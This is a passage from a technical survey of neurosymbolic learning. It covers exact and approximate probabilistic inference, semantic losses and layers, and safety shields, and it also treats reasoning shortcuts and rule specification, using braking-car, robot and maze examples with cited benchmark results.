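Some queries are harder to compute on a compiled circuit than others. For example, to find the most probable combination of concept values given that the car brakes, an auditor has to maximize over the concepts and sum over the program's other uncertain facts. Kiesel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time in the size of the circuit if the maximized variables come first, but circuits with this order can be exponentially larger than unrestricted ones.

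### Sending gradients back

The arithmetic circuit contains only sums and products, so DeepProbLog can differentiate it with the dual-number method that Scallop also uses. Write $c_i$ for the derivative of $P(q)$ with respect to the network output $p_i$. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'(P(q))\,\sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta p_i$$

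The circuit supplies the $c_i$, and ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradients $\nabla_\theta p_i$. Suppose we train the network to raise the probability of `ok` for the car. Shifting a little probability from accelerating to braking raises it by 0.92 times the shift. But the network can also satisfy the rules by failing to detect a hazard. The derivative is −0.06 for the red light and −0.12 for the car in front, so training also lowers both detectors' outputs, whether or not the hazards are present.

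The program can contain learnable probabilities of its own. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a fraction of the labels in digit addition with random numbers and added the fact "this label is noise" to the program, with a probability to be learned. With 80% of the labels corrupted, this program still reached 73% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 46% without the extra fact. It estimated the share of noisy labels at 0.803. This estimate is easy to interpret because the number attached to the fact is an ordinary probability.

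### What is paid once and what is paid per example

Weighted model counting is #P-complete. The class NP covers problems of deciding whether a solution exists, while #P covers problems of counting the solutions. If every weight is one half, each of the $2^n$ assignments has weight $2^{-n}$, so multiplying the weighted count by $2^n$ gives the number of models. The formula is satisfiable exactly when that number is above zero, so weighted model counting is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, which is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists.

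*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) explains that compiling a formula into a deterministic and decomposable circuit is #P-hard, but evaluating the finished circuit takes time linear in its size. Only the probabilities change from one training step to the next, so a system can "compile once and evaluate often".

Manhaeve and colleagues timed both steps. For single-digit addition, grounding and compiling took 0.01 seconds per example on average, and evaluating the network and circuit took 0.002. For a simplified poker game, their largest program, the figures were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. They also noticed that all pairs of images with the same sum lead to the same circuit. The 29,500 training examples for single-digit addition therefore need only 19 compilations. At 0.01 seconds each, these take about a fifth of a second instead of nearly five minutes.

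This saving shrinks as the numbers get longer. Two four-digit numbers have 19,999 possible sums, but the 60,000 MNIST training images yield only 7,500 examples if each image is used once. Most examples therefore need a new formula, which is also much larger. The car benefits more from reuse because it uses the same small circuit for every image. A developer can compile that circuit before deployment and know exactly how many operations each decision will take.

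The formula itself may be too large to write down. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* that it can grow exponentially before the compiler starts. If any location in the warehouse robot example may connect to any other, there are 326 routes to the hazard that visit no place twice when there are 7 locations, and almost ten million when there are 12.

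### Approximate gradients are hard too

Training needs only gradients, and approximate ones might be enough. Maene and colleagues examined whether this makes the task easier. The exact derivative is a difference between two weighted model counts, so computing it is also #P-complete. Estimating it with a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$, except with a small probability $\delta$, is still NP-hard for formulas in general. They chose relative error because, when the true gradient is small, an estimator that always returns zero has a tiny squared error, but the network would learn nothing from it.

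The obvious estimator samples random worlds and checks whether the formula holds in each. The number of samples it needs is inversely proportional to the formula's probability. If a formula has 40 facts, each true with probability one half, and only one model, a random world satisfies it about once in a trillion tries.

The problem becomes easier late in training, when the network is confident and a single proof accounts for most of the probability. Maene and colleagues trained a network on sums of four-digit numbers with exact inference and compared sampled gradients with the exact ones. The sampled gradients were useless at first and became accurate after about 700 steps, but the network had been trained with exact inference up to that point. Their theory suggests that large problems may never reach the easy stage by sampling alone, because the share of facts the network can get wrong at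 that stage shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of facts.

They also proposed an estimator, WeightME, which samples only from the models of the formula. The number of samples it needs doesn't grow with the size of the formula, though drawing each one requires a solver for an NP-hard problem. On the competition formulas, WeightME's average cosine similarity to the exact gradient was between 0.72 and 0.82, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product version of fuzzy logic and less than 0.04 for plain sampling with 10,000 worlds.

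Maene and colleagues also tried to raise the probability of 33 of the easier formulas using fast approximations, but no method succeeded consistently, even though exact solvers can easily handle all 33. None of the slower approximations finished every competition formula within five minutes each, and the solvers they relied on could not fully match an exact compiler. The benchmark favors exact methods because it includes only formulas that exact solvers can handle. Still, there seems to be little reason to approximate for problems of that size.

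The hardness result has an exception. If a formula is a plain list of alternative proofs, a known sampling method approximates its probability efficiently and with guarantees. Datalog without negation produces such formulas, so the method works for the robot's `danger` as long as the list of routes isn't too long.

### Searching instead of compiling

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) computes the query's probability without building the formula, by assigning values to the uncertain facts one at a time. After each assignment, it calls an *oracle*, a procedure that returns 1 if the query is now certain to hold, 0 if certain to fail, and "undecided" otherwise. DPNL branches further only when the oracle returns "undecided". The result is exact if the oracle is never wrong when it returns 0 or 1 and always decides once every fact has a value. An oracle that returns "undecided" too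 often slows the search but doesn't change the result.

For the car, DPNL might branch on the action first. If the car brakes, the rules hold whatever is on the road, so this branch contributes 0.7 and needs no further splitting. If the car accelerates, DPNL checks for a red light. A red light means the rules are broken; otherwise, DPNL checks for a car in front. The total is 0.724, computed from four regions instead of eight complete assignments.

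DPNL saves more work in digit addition. For a target of 63, it can start with the two units digits. The pair 8 and 4 adds up to 12, which doesn't end in 3, so the oracle rules out all hundred combinations of tens digits at once. Only ten of the hundred possible pairs of units digits pass this check.

Valentin and colleagues trained several systems on sums of two $N$-digit numbers, using only the sums as labels. The table gives test accuracy and the average reasoning time per training example. A timeout means the whole training run exceeded 24 hours, or 48 hours for $N=8$.

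| System | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timeout |
| DPNL, time limit per example | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Scallop, exact | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Scallop, k = 3 | 82.6%, 0.02 s | 75.2%, 0.95 s | timeout | timeout |
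| A-NeSI, "explain" variant | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

A-NeSI, by van Krieken and colleagues (2023), trains additional neural networks to imitate the inference, so its time hardly depends on $N$. All systems ran on CPUs only and, up to $N=4$, trained for a single pass over the data. This short training puts A-NeSI at a disadvantage, because van Krieken and colleagues reported 92.6% accuracy for $N=4$ after 100 passes. At $N=8$, where every system trained for longer, A-NeSI came close to DPNL's accuracy, which varied widely between runs, and was more than fifty times faster.

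The Scallop rows need more caution because "exact" Scallop here is Scallop's top-k method with a very large $k$ (about a trillion for $N=2$), not a method designed for exact inference. The Scallop program also assembles both complete numbers before adding them, which gives 10,000 candidates for each at $N=4$, whereas DPNL's oracle works digit by digit.

The encoding may matter more than the inference algorithm in this benchmark. In column addition, each column depends on the columns to its right only through a carry of 0 or 1. A program that tracks the probability of each carry can compute the exact probability of a four-digit sum from 70 products, even though there are a hundred million ways to read the eight digits. Counting is hard in the worst case, but addition is an easy instance if the program uses this structure. The timeouts therefore show that these systems did not find it, and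 other problems of similar size may or may not have such structure.

Scaling was not a problem in a second experiment, which classified leaf images into 11 species. A network predicted each leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a fixed decision tree turned these into a species. The three features have only 120 combinations, so Scallop with $k=120$ keeps every proof and its inference is exact. It took 55 minutes and reached 76.9% accuracy, while ordinary top-k Scallop reached 77.1% in five and a half minutes, a tenth of the time.

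DPNL reached 80.8% on the leaves in about ten minutes, while DeepProbLog reached 43.3% in just over an hour. All exact systems should compute the same probabilities from the same network outputs, so the gap must come from how the systems were set up and trained. REINFORCE, a simple method that samples feature values and treats the tree as a black box, reached 79.6% in under seven minutes.

Training also takes much more computation than answering a single query. When Valentin and colleagues tested the reasoning alone, on random digit probabilities, ProbLog timed out only from $N=7$. In the training experiment, DeepProbLog already failed at $N=3$ because it had to process thousands of examples. A developer could therefore train with an approximation and switch to exact inference in the deployed system. This reverses the advice to use a large $k$ in training and a small one afterwards, and it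 makes more sense when a supervisor relies on the probability.

### Bounds from an unfinished search

A search can also stop early and still give a reliable answer. ApproxDPNL, the approximate version of DPNL, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the exact probability, starting at 0 and 1. When the oracle returns 1 for a region, the algorithm adds that region's probability to the lower bound. When it returns 0, the algorithm subtracts it from the upper bound. For the car, the bounds develop like this:

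| Region settled | Probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0 | 1 |
| brake | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| accelerate, red light | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| accelerate, no red light, car | 0.096 | 0.7 | 0.724 |
| accelerate, no red light, no car | 0.024 | 0.724 | 0.724 |

To check whether the rules hold with probability above 0.5, the algorithm can stop after the first region. The gap between the bounds always equals the probability of the regions it hasn't settled. ProbLog's older bounds work similarly but come from searching through proofs, whereas ApproxDPNL searches through assignments and trains the network at the same time.

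This would help with the silent alarm. Suppose the robot's supervisor has very little time, and ApproxDPNL has settled only two regions: e1 closed, and e1 and e2 both open. The bounds on `danger` are then 0.45 and 0.9, on either side of the 0.6 limit, so a cautious supervisor stops the robot. Top-1 inference returns 0.504, which is below the limit, so the robot would continue. Negation also works, because bounds of 0.45 and 0.9 on `danger` give bounds of 0.1 and 0.55 on `proceed`.

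Top-k proofs and A-NeSI return a single number without bounds on the exact probability. For top-k, a user can work out bounds from the discarded proofs in some programs. A-NeSI speeds up inference by putting another trained network between the rules and the answer, so the only evidence that its estimate follows the rules is its performance on test cases.

The guarantee is more useful when the interval is narrow, but training tolerates very wide intervals. Valentin and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.4 or 0.5 for digit addition and lost about one percentage point of accuracy at most. Their multiplicative guarantee allows the estimate to be off by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and an estimate of 0.4, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.6. A network can learn from such estimates, but a supervisor with a limit of 0.5 couldn't use this one, because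 the true probability could be on either side of the limit.

Training can also fail when the search time is only slightly too short. In one experiment, the system classified 4 × 4 grids of digit images as valid or invalid Sudokus. With up to 0.06 seconds of search per grid, accuracy was close to or below the 50% expected from guessing. It jumped to 82% at 0.07 seconds and 88% at 0.08, and longer searches added little. Exact inference reached 91% but took 45 minutes per run, compared with 5 for the time-limited version. On 9 × 9 grids, exact inference timed out, while the time-limited version reached 76% using a digit classifier with some pretraining.

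### Faster circuits

Graphics processors are fast when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Arithmetic circuits are irregular because each node takes its inputs from different places, so many systems evaluated them one node at a time on the main processor. KLay reorganizes a circuit into layers. Each layer depends only on the one before, which lets a graphics processor compute all the nodes in a layer together. In the car's circuit, the 0.7 for braking is ready before the multiplication has finished, so KLay adds a one-input node that passes it to the final sum. KLay also merges identical parts of different circuits, such as the circuits for the 19 possible sums of two digits.

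None of this changes the probability, and the system still has to compile the circuit first. Measurements of DeepLog, a framework that builds on KLay, show both the gain and its limits. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) reports the average time to evaluate the network and the circuit for one addition query, using measurements from *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), which introduced the framework.

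| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, main processor | DeepLog, main processor | DeepLog, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 ms | 0.011 ms | 0.0006 ms |
| 2 | 35 ms | 0.041 ms | 0.0015 ms |
| 3 | 132 ms | 2.4 ms | 0.15 ms |
| 4 | no result | 196 ms | 54 ms |

For one digit, DeepLog on a GPU is about ten thousand times as fast as DeepProbLog. But going from three digits to four makes DeepLog more than 350 times slower, and the GPU's speed advantage over the CPU drops from a factor of 16 to less than 4. These times exclude compilation, so they can't be compared with the 24-hour timeouts above. DeepLog can also be set to use fuzzy logic instead of probabilities, so a reviewer again has to know the setting to interpret the number.

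Lobster and Dolphin also change only how the computation is run. Lobster runs Scallop's kind of reasoning on graphics processors. Dolphin (Naik and colleagues, 2025) leaves the symbolic reasoning on the main processor and moves the calculation of probabilities and gradients to the graphics processor. Neither makes an approximate method exact. If Lobster tracks one proof per fact, it still produces the top-1 answer, but sooner.

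In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed custom hardware. They first profiled six systems, most of which combine a language model with symbolic or probabilistic reasoning, and found that the reasoning took between 35% and 64% of the running time. Their design was 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and embedded graphics processors. Part of the speedup comes from pruning the reasoning model. Pruning preserved accuracy on their tasks, but the hardware no longer runs exactly the original model.

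### A different question

In *DeepProofLog*, Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues assign probabilities to derivations instead of possible worlds. At each step of a proof, a neural network takes what remains to be proved as input and gives a probability to each possible next step. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of all its successful derivations. Training rewards the system for proving true queries and penalizes it for proving false ones, as in reinforcement learning.

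When the number of distinct intermediate goals is manageable, DeepProofLog computes the sum exactly by solving each goal once and reusing the result. Jiao and colleagues note that standard benchmarks, including digit addition, often look combinatorial but can be encoded in a way that keeps this number manageable. Training took 25 minutes and reached 94% accuracy on four-digit numbers, and took 106 minutes and reached 38% on 100-digit numbers. The drop is less bad than it looks, because adding two 100-digit numbers requires getting all 200 digits right. A classifier that gets 99.07% of single digits right would get only 15% of these sums right. A second version, which learns from sampled derivations, did well up to 15 digits but had zero accuracy at 100.

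In the same comparison, KLay timed out on four-digit numbers, while Scallop finished them in 74 minutes with 92% accuracy. Valentin and colleagues had found that Scallop could not finish that task in a day. Results vary so much between setups that a timeout is weak evidence about a system unless one also knows the program, the settings and the hardware.

DeepProofLog is fast, but its probabilities mean something different. With possible worlds, 0.92 for `brake` is the probability that there is a red light or a car in front. DeepProofLog has to divide its probability between the two braking rules, and the result is the probability that its prover derives `brake`. The two probabilities can agree in digit addition, where each way of reading the images leads to at most one derivation of the sum. They differ when one situation supports several proofs, such as when there is both a red light and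 a car in front. The programs that Jiao and colleagues consider also contain no negation, so the car's third rule, `accelerate :- not brake`, has no direct counterpart in their system.

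## What a built-in rule guarantees about the output

Correctly calculating the probability that a car obeys its rules does not prevent it from breaking them. When a separate selector network chose the action, exact inference gave a probability of 0.724 that the car obeyed its rules, but the selector could still make the car accelerate toward a red light. A hard constraint prevents the selector from choosing that action.

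Write $\hat c$ for the concepts a system reports for an input $x$, $\hat y$ for its output, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $K$ for the rules. The rules are a hard constraint if

$$(\hat c,\hat y)\models K\quad\text{for every input }x\text{ and all weights }\theta,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". "All weights" includes the random weights of a network that nobody has trained yet. The guarantee therefore needs no test data and survives retraining, but for the same reason it carries no information about what the network has learned.

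### When a program derives the output

When a program derives the action from the concepts, the action follows the program's rules by construction. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) shows the same for DeepProbLog, whose program gives probability zero to every pairing of concepts and answer that breaks the rules.

The system still has to report the concepts and the output together. Take the earlier case of 0.4 for a red light and 0.45 for a car in front, where `brake` has probability 0.67. Each hazard is more likely absent than present, so a report made concept by concept describes an empty road, and "empty road, brake" contradicts the program. A designer can avoid the contradiction in two ways:

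- Report the most probable combination overall, which is an empty road and `accelerate` (0.33).
- Pick the most probable action, `brake`, and then the most probable concepts that lead to it, which are a car in front and no red light (0.27).

Both reports obey the rules, but the car stops only under the second policy. The rules don't settle which one to use.

### Deleting the forbidden combinations

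A network that predicts the action itself needs another mechanism. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that sets every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest. Let $v$ be a complete combination of concept values and action, and $q_\theta(v\mid x)$ the probability the network gives it. The *semantic probabilistic layer* computes

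$$p(v\mid x)=\frac{q_\theta(v\mid x)\,\mathbb 1[v\models K]}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{v\,\models\,K}q_\theta(v\mid x),$$

where $\mathbb 1[v\models K]$ is 1 if $v$ obeys the rules and 0 otherwise. $Z(x)$ is the weighted model count of the rules, so the layer relies on the compiled circuits that DeepProbLog also uses. At test time it outputs the most probable combination that remains. The network's outputs don't have to be independent, because Ahmed and colleagues represent $q_\theta$ as a circuit that can express correlations.

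*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the layer with a driving rule: if the light is green and the road is clear, go forward. Suppose the network assigns independent probabilities of 0.9 to green, 0.8 to clear and 0.1 to forward. The most probable combination is then green, clear and not forward, which is the only combination the rule forbids.

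| Green | Clear | Action | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | stay | 0.648 | 0 |
| yes | no | stay | 0.162 | 0.460 |
| yes | yes | forward | 0.072 | 0.205 |
| no | yes | stay | 0.072 | 0.205 |
| yes | no | forward | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| no | no | stay | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| no | yes | forward | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| no | no | forward | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The layer satisfies the rule by changing the description of the road instead of making the car go. The probability of a clear road falls from 0.8 to 0.43, while the probability of going forward rises only from 0.1 to 0.28, so the layer outputs "green, not clear, stay".

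This happens because changing any one of the three values turns the forbidden combination into an allowed one, and changing the least certain value lowers the probability least. Switching the light or the action makes the combination nine times less probable, but switching the road makes it only four times less probable, so the road value changes. The formula does not distinguish between a value that describes the scene and one that represents a decision.

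In this case the car merely waits, but the same mechanism is dangerous with the rule "if the light is red, brake". Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for a red light but only 0.05 for braking. The most probable allowed combination is then "no red light, accelerate", with probability 0.66 after rescaling. The network detected the red light correctly, but its confident error about braking removed the light from the final output.

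A program that derives the action can't do this. Given the same 0.9 and 0.8, the rule `forward :- green, clear.` yields `forward` with probability 0.72. The program never uses the network's 0.1 for going forward, and information flows only from the concepts to the action. (It is also a stricter rule, because it allows the car to go forward only on green with a clear road.)

### A penalty in training

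The *semantic loss*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same quantity $Z(x)$ as a training penalty:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SL}}=-\log Z(x)$$

For the green-light example, the penalty is −log 0.352, or about 1.04. It would be zero if the network gave the forbidden combination no probability. Training balances this penalty against the ordinary loss. The network doesn't use the rule at test time, so with these numbers it outputs the forbidden "green, clear, stay".

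Ahmed and colleagues measured the difference on three tasks: finding the shortest path through a small grid with missing edges, completing a person's ranking of sushi, and finding the cheapest route across a map from the video game Warcraft II. The rules define which paths or rankings are valid.

| Task | Obeys the rules: plain network | semantic loss | layer | Exactly correct: plain network | semantic loss | layer |
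|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Sushi rankings | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft routes | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

The penalty helps a great deal on two tasks and hardly at all on the third. The layer never breaks a rule and is also the most accurate. Even so, more than three fifths of its grid paths are valid but incorrect.

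### Shields

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes shields that depend only on a specification, a simplified model of the environment, and the agent's observed inputs and outputs. The agent can be arbitrarily complex, but someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

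*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to predictions in general. The software corrects a network's output so that it meets a list of logical requirements or linear inequalities, whatever the input. A developer can build the correction into training or add it to a finished network. One sample file requires every traffic light to be exactly one of red, yellow and green. All four lines in the file begin with "not a traffic light, or", so an output that marks red and green but no traffic light satisfies them all.

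These shields give a yes-or-no verdict, whereas Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a ProbLog program to calculate how likely each action is to be safe. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the shielded probability is

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}\;\pi(a\mid s).$$

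In the braking-car example, the extractor gives a probability of 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, and the selector accelerates with probability 0.3. Accelerating is safe with probability 0.08 and braking is always safe, so the shield cuts the probability of accelerating from 0.3 to 0.024/0.724, or about 0.03. It would reach zero only if the extractor were completely certain of a hazard. The shield does the same calculation as the semantic layer, but with the concepts summed out, so it behaves the same way on the green-light example, where it gives `forward` a probability of 0.28.

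Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, as measured by the program. This guarantee doesn't rule out actual violations in the game. In their three games, agents trained with shielding committed about half as many violations as unshielded agents.

### Vacuous satisfaction

An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, which logicians call *vacuous satisfaction*. The green-light rule is easy to satisfy this way because six of the seven allowed combinations have a light that isn't green or a road that isn't clear. The layer moves probability toward those six, and the chance that the "if" part holds falls from 0.72 to 0.20.

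The semantic loss has the same effect during training. In the green-light example, the derivative of $Z$ is 0.72 with respect to the probability of going forward, −0.72 for the green light and −0.81 for the clear road. Lowering the probability of a clear road therefore reduces the penalty faster than raising the probability of going forward. Unless the labels counteract this, the network can learn to stop recognizing the conditions under which the rule applies.

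Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, showed with handwritten digits that a network can satisfy a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. They removed the labels from all training images of a 6 and supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. Networks trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule on 97% of the test images of a 6 but recognized none of them as a 6, because they had learned to avoid the answer 9 for the rotated images. Li and colleagues then added variables that track, for each example, which part of the rule is being satisfied. With these, the network recognized 97.7% of the sixes.

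In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) repeated the test with more systems. A network that reads digits properly would score close to 0% in the first column below and 100% in the second, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

| System | Rotated 6 not read as 9 | 6 recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 100% | 0% |
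| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 96.9% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog, based on stochastic grammars | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The remedy that had worked for Li and colleagues failed here. It may be sensitive to the training setup, which differed between the two studies. Takemura and Inoue used only 10,000 training examples and five passes over them. Their own method did worse when they hid the 9 instead of the 6, recognizing 65.6% of the 9s.

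DeepProbLog failed this test even though it obeys its rules by construction, because the test examines the digit classifier alone and the guarantee applies to the classifier and the program together. Marconato and colleagues observe that DeepProbLog's reasoning layer has the same effect on the network as the semantic loss. Both reward any concepts that fit the rules, even if those concepts are wrong.

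### Symbols and the scene

The guarantee covers the symbols `red_light` and `accelerate`, not the actual light and car that safety depends on. A car that fails to detect a red light can accelerate through it without breaking the built-in rule, like the earlier car whose extractor never reported a hazard. A monitor that checked every output against the rules would not detect the error.

The guarantee is still useful if the program derives the action. If the rules are right for the situation, correct concepts always lead to a permitted action, so the car can break a rule on the real road only when at least one concept is wrong. Its rate of violations therefore can't exceed the extractor's error rate, which a developer can estimate on labeled images. A semantic layer can replace a correct concept with a wrong one, so a developer who uses one has to measure errors in the final report as well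 as in the detector's output.

Correct symbols may also leave out something that matters. In one of Yang and colleagues' games, a car race, the agent must stay off the grass. The agent's safety sensors detect nearby grass but don't capture the car's inertia. Even with perfect sensors, an agent with a conventional shield, which rejects actions it classifies as unsafe, left the track 18% more often than an agent with no shield.

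Looking further ahead reduces violations but requires far more computation. In a Pacman-like game, Yang and colleagues extended the shield's program from one step to three, and violations fell by about 30%. With four steps, the circuit had grown from 116 nodes to 373,676, and a single evaluation took 27 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) gives a driving example of the same problem. Accelerating toward a green light is safe at that moment but may leave too little distance to stop when the light turns red. The paper's method shields whole maneuvers, such as driving to the next intersection, instead of single actions. A learned model, the critic, estimates the probability that every step of a maneuver will be safe. On a simulated city map, an agent that learned its critic during training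 committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent choosing among the same maneuvers. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so these results don't include perception errors. The critic learns from experience, so its estimates have no built-in guarantee.

### What differentiability adds

A differentiable program supplies derivatives, and only training uses them. Once the weights are fixed, a developer can take the most likely value of each concept and run the same rules in an ordinary Datalog engine. Three lines of Python after a classifier would do as well:

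```
action = "stay"
if green and clear:
    action = "forward"
```

This code has the same guarantee as DeepProbLog, for every image and any values of the weights. Rounding the concepts can change the action, but the action will still be consistent with the rounded concepts.

The same separation works for layers that constrain a predicted action. In *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) train a network without any rules and then output its most probable allowed combination. They prove that the output always obeys the rules and that, if the true labels also obey them, this step never changes an entirely correct prediction, because a correct combination that was already the most probable stays the most probable. This second result does not apply to the green-light example, where the network's first choice was forbidden.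 Finding the most probable allowed combination can also be feasible when training through the rules is not, because that training requires adding up the probabilities of all allowed combinations.

Defenders of differentiable rules reply that training through them adapts the network to the rules it will work with. Ledaguenel and colleagues tested this on digits, everyday images with a two-level class hierarchy, and ImageNet photos from 271 related classes. Networks trained through the rules learned faster. Their advantage was largest in the first passes over the data and then shrank considerably, and it mattered less for larger networks. But every class was labeled, so the experiment doesn't cover learning without concept labels, which is the main reason to train through the rules.

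Other evidence is harder to interpret. Stoian and colleagues report that using PiShield in training raised average precision from 0.288 to 0.303 on a road-event dataset with 243 requirements. But they compare it with a network whose outputs were uncorrected, so correcting the outputs could have produced the gain even without PiShield in training. Yang and colleagues found about 25% fewer violations with their differentiable shield than with a rejecting one, even with perfect sensors. They argue that an agent behind a rejecting shield learns poorly because it never takes the rejections into account. But their method also includes a semantic loss, which accounts for part of the advantage, since agents committed more violations without it.

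Adaptation can also make the network depend on its rules. Suppose training through the semantic layer raises the probabilities of green and clear to 0.99 each but leaves forward at 0.1. The layer outputs "green, clear, forward" with probability 0.83, so the system drives correctly and training does little to correct the 0.1. If a developer later removes the rule, the car stays stopped at every green light. A network can also compensate for loose rules. When Bortolotti and colleagues used rules that were too permissive for the Warcraft task, accuracy barely suffered, which they attribute to the network learning to avoid the extra combinations. Ledaguenel and colleagues therefore see training without the rules as an advantage when the rules may change after training.

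## Writing the rules as a specification

If a built-in rule is wrong, the system applies it to every input, so the guarantee is useful only if people can get the rules right. A developer can express the wanted behavior as a logic program, through training examples, or as a mathematical property of an end-to-end network.

### A maze planner as a text

Scallop's maze game takes place on a grid of 5 × 5 cells, where a player must reach a goal without touching an enemy. Li and colleagues let a network classify each cell of the image and leave the planning to nine rules. In the notation of the earlier examples, and without three of the four rules for directions, they are:

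```
safe(X, Y) :- cell(X, Y), not enemy(X, Y).
edge(X, Y, X, Y2, up) :- safe(X, Y), safe(X, Y2), Y2 is Y + 1.
next_pos(P, Q, A) :- actor(X, Y), edge(X, Y, P, Q, A).
path(X, Y, X, Y) :- next_pos(X, Y, _).
path(X, Y, P, Q) :- path(X, Y, R, S), edge(R, S, P, Q, _).
next_action(A) :- goal(R, S), next_pos(P, Q, A), path(P, Q, R, S).
```

`cell` lists the 25 positions, and `_` stands for any value. An edge joins two neighboring safe cells. `next_pos` lists the cells the player can reach in one move, and `path` extends a route one edge at a time. `next_action` accepts a move if a safe route leads from the new cell to the goal.

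Anyone can test these rules without a network. If the player is at (0, 0), the goal at (2, 0) and an enemy between them at (1, 0), the program derives only `up`. A reader can also prove that, on any board, an accepted move never leads onto a cell marked `enemy`. This is because the last rule requires `next_pos`, which requires an edge, and an edge only leads to a safe cell.

Testing also reveals gaps in the rules. Without the enemy at (1, 0), the program derives both `right` and `up`, because a player who moves up can still reach the goal. On a board without enemies, it accepts every move that stays on the grid, so a player could obey the rules and step back and forth forever. Li and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that they left out of the printed program. They give every cell a probability of 0.99, which makes longer routes score lower. If enemies surround the goal, the program derives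 no action, so the programmer has to decide what should happen.

Training examples can't replace such a proof, because no number of labeled boards establishes what a network will do on the next one. A reward is shorter to write than the rules. In this game it is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and Li and colleagues train their agent with only this reward. But it only measures performance in games that the agent has played.

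### Enemies in pixels

Suppose a developer wants an end-to-end network to satisfy the same property, that if the next cell contains an enemy, the network doesn't move there. Stating this property requires a formula for which input images show an enemy in which cell, and each image is 200 × 200 color pixels, or 120,000 numbers. In a computer game, the developer could avoid this problem by generating every test image from a known board. But nobody can write a formula for which street photographs show a red light.

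The logic program doesn't contain such a formula either, because it leaves the meaning of `enemy` to the network. It separates recognizing an enemy, which the network can learn well from examples, from deciding what to do about one, which a few rules handle better. Somebody still has to choose the symbols, and Chiatti and colleagues count this manual work as a drawback of symbolic representations.

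### Properties in meters

Some networks take measurements as input, and for them a precise property is possible without a symbolic layer. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, verify a small network that keeps a simulated car on the road in a crosswind. The road is 6 meters wide, the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 meters. The network receives the current sensor reading $x$ and the previous one $y$, both measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in velocity $v$. The car never leaves the road if the network satisfies

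$$|v+2x-y|<1.25\quad\text{whenever } |x|\le 3.25 \text{ and } |y|\le 3.25.$$

An engineer who knows nothing about machine learning can check this condition. But the network doesn't receive meters. The software first rescales each reading to a number between 0 and 1, with $x_0=(x+4)/8$ and $x_1=(y+4)/8$. For the network itself, the same condition is

$$2.75<v+16x_0-8x_1<5.25\quad\text{whenever } 0.09375\le x_0,x_1\le 0.90625.$$

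The proof about the car's motion needs the version in meters, and tools that verify networks need the rescaled one. Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical method for linking the two. Developers usually write the property separately for training, for the network verifier and for the proof about the rest of the system, and rely on their own judgment that the three versions agree.

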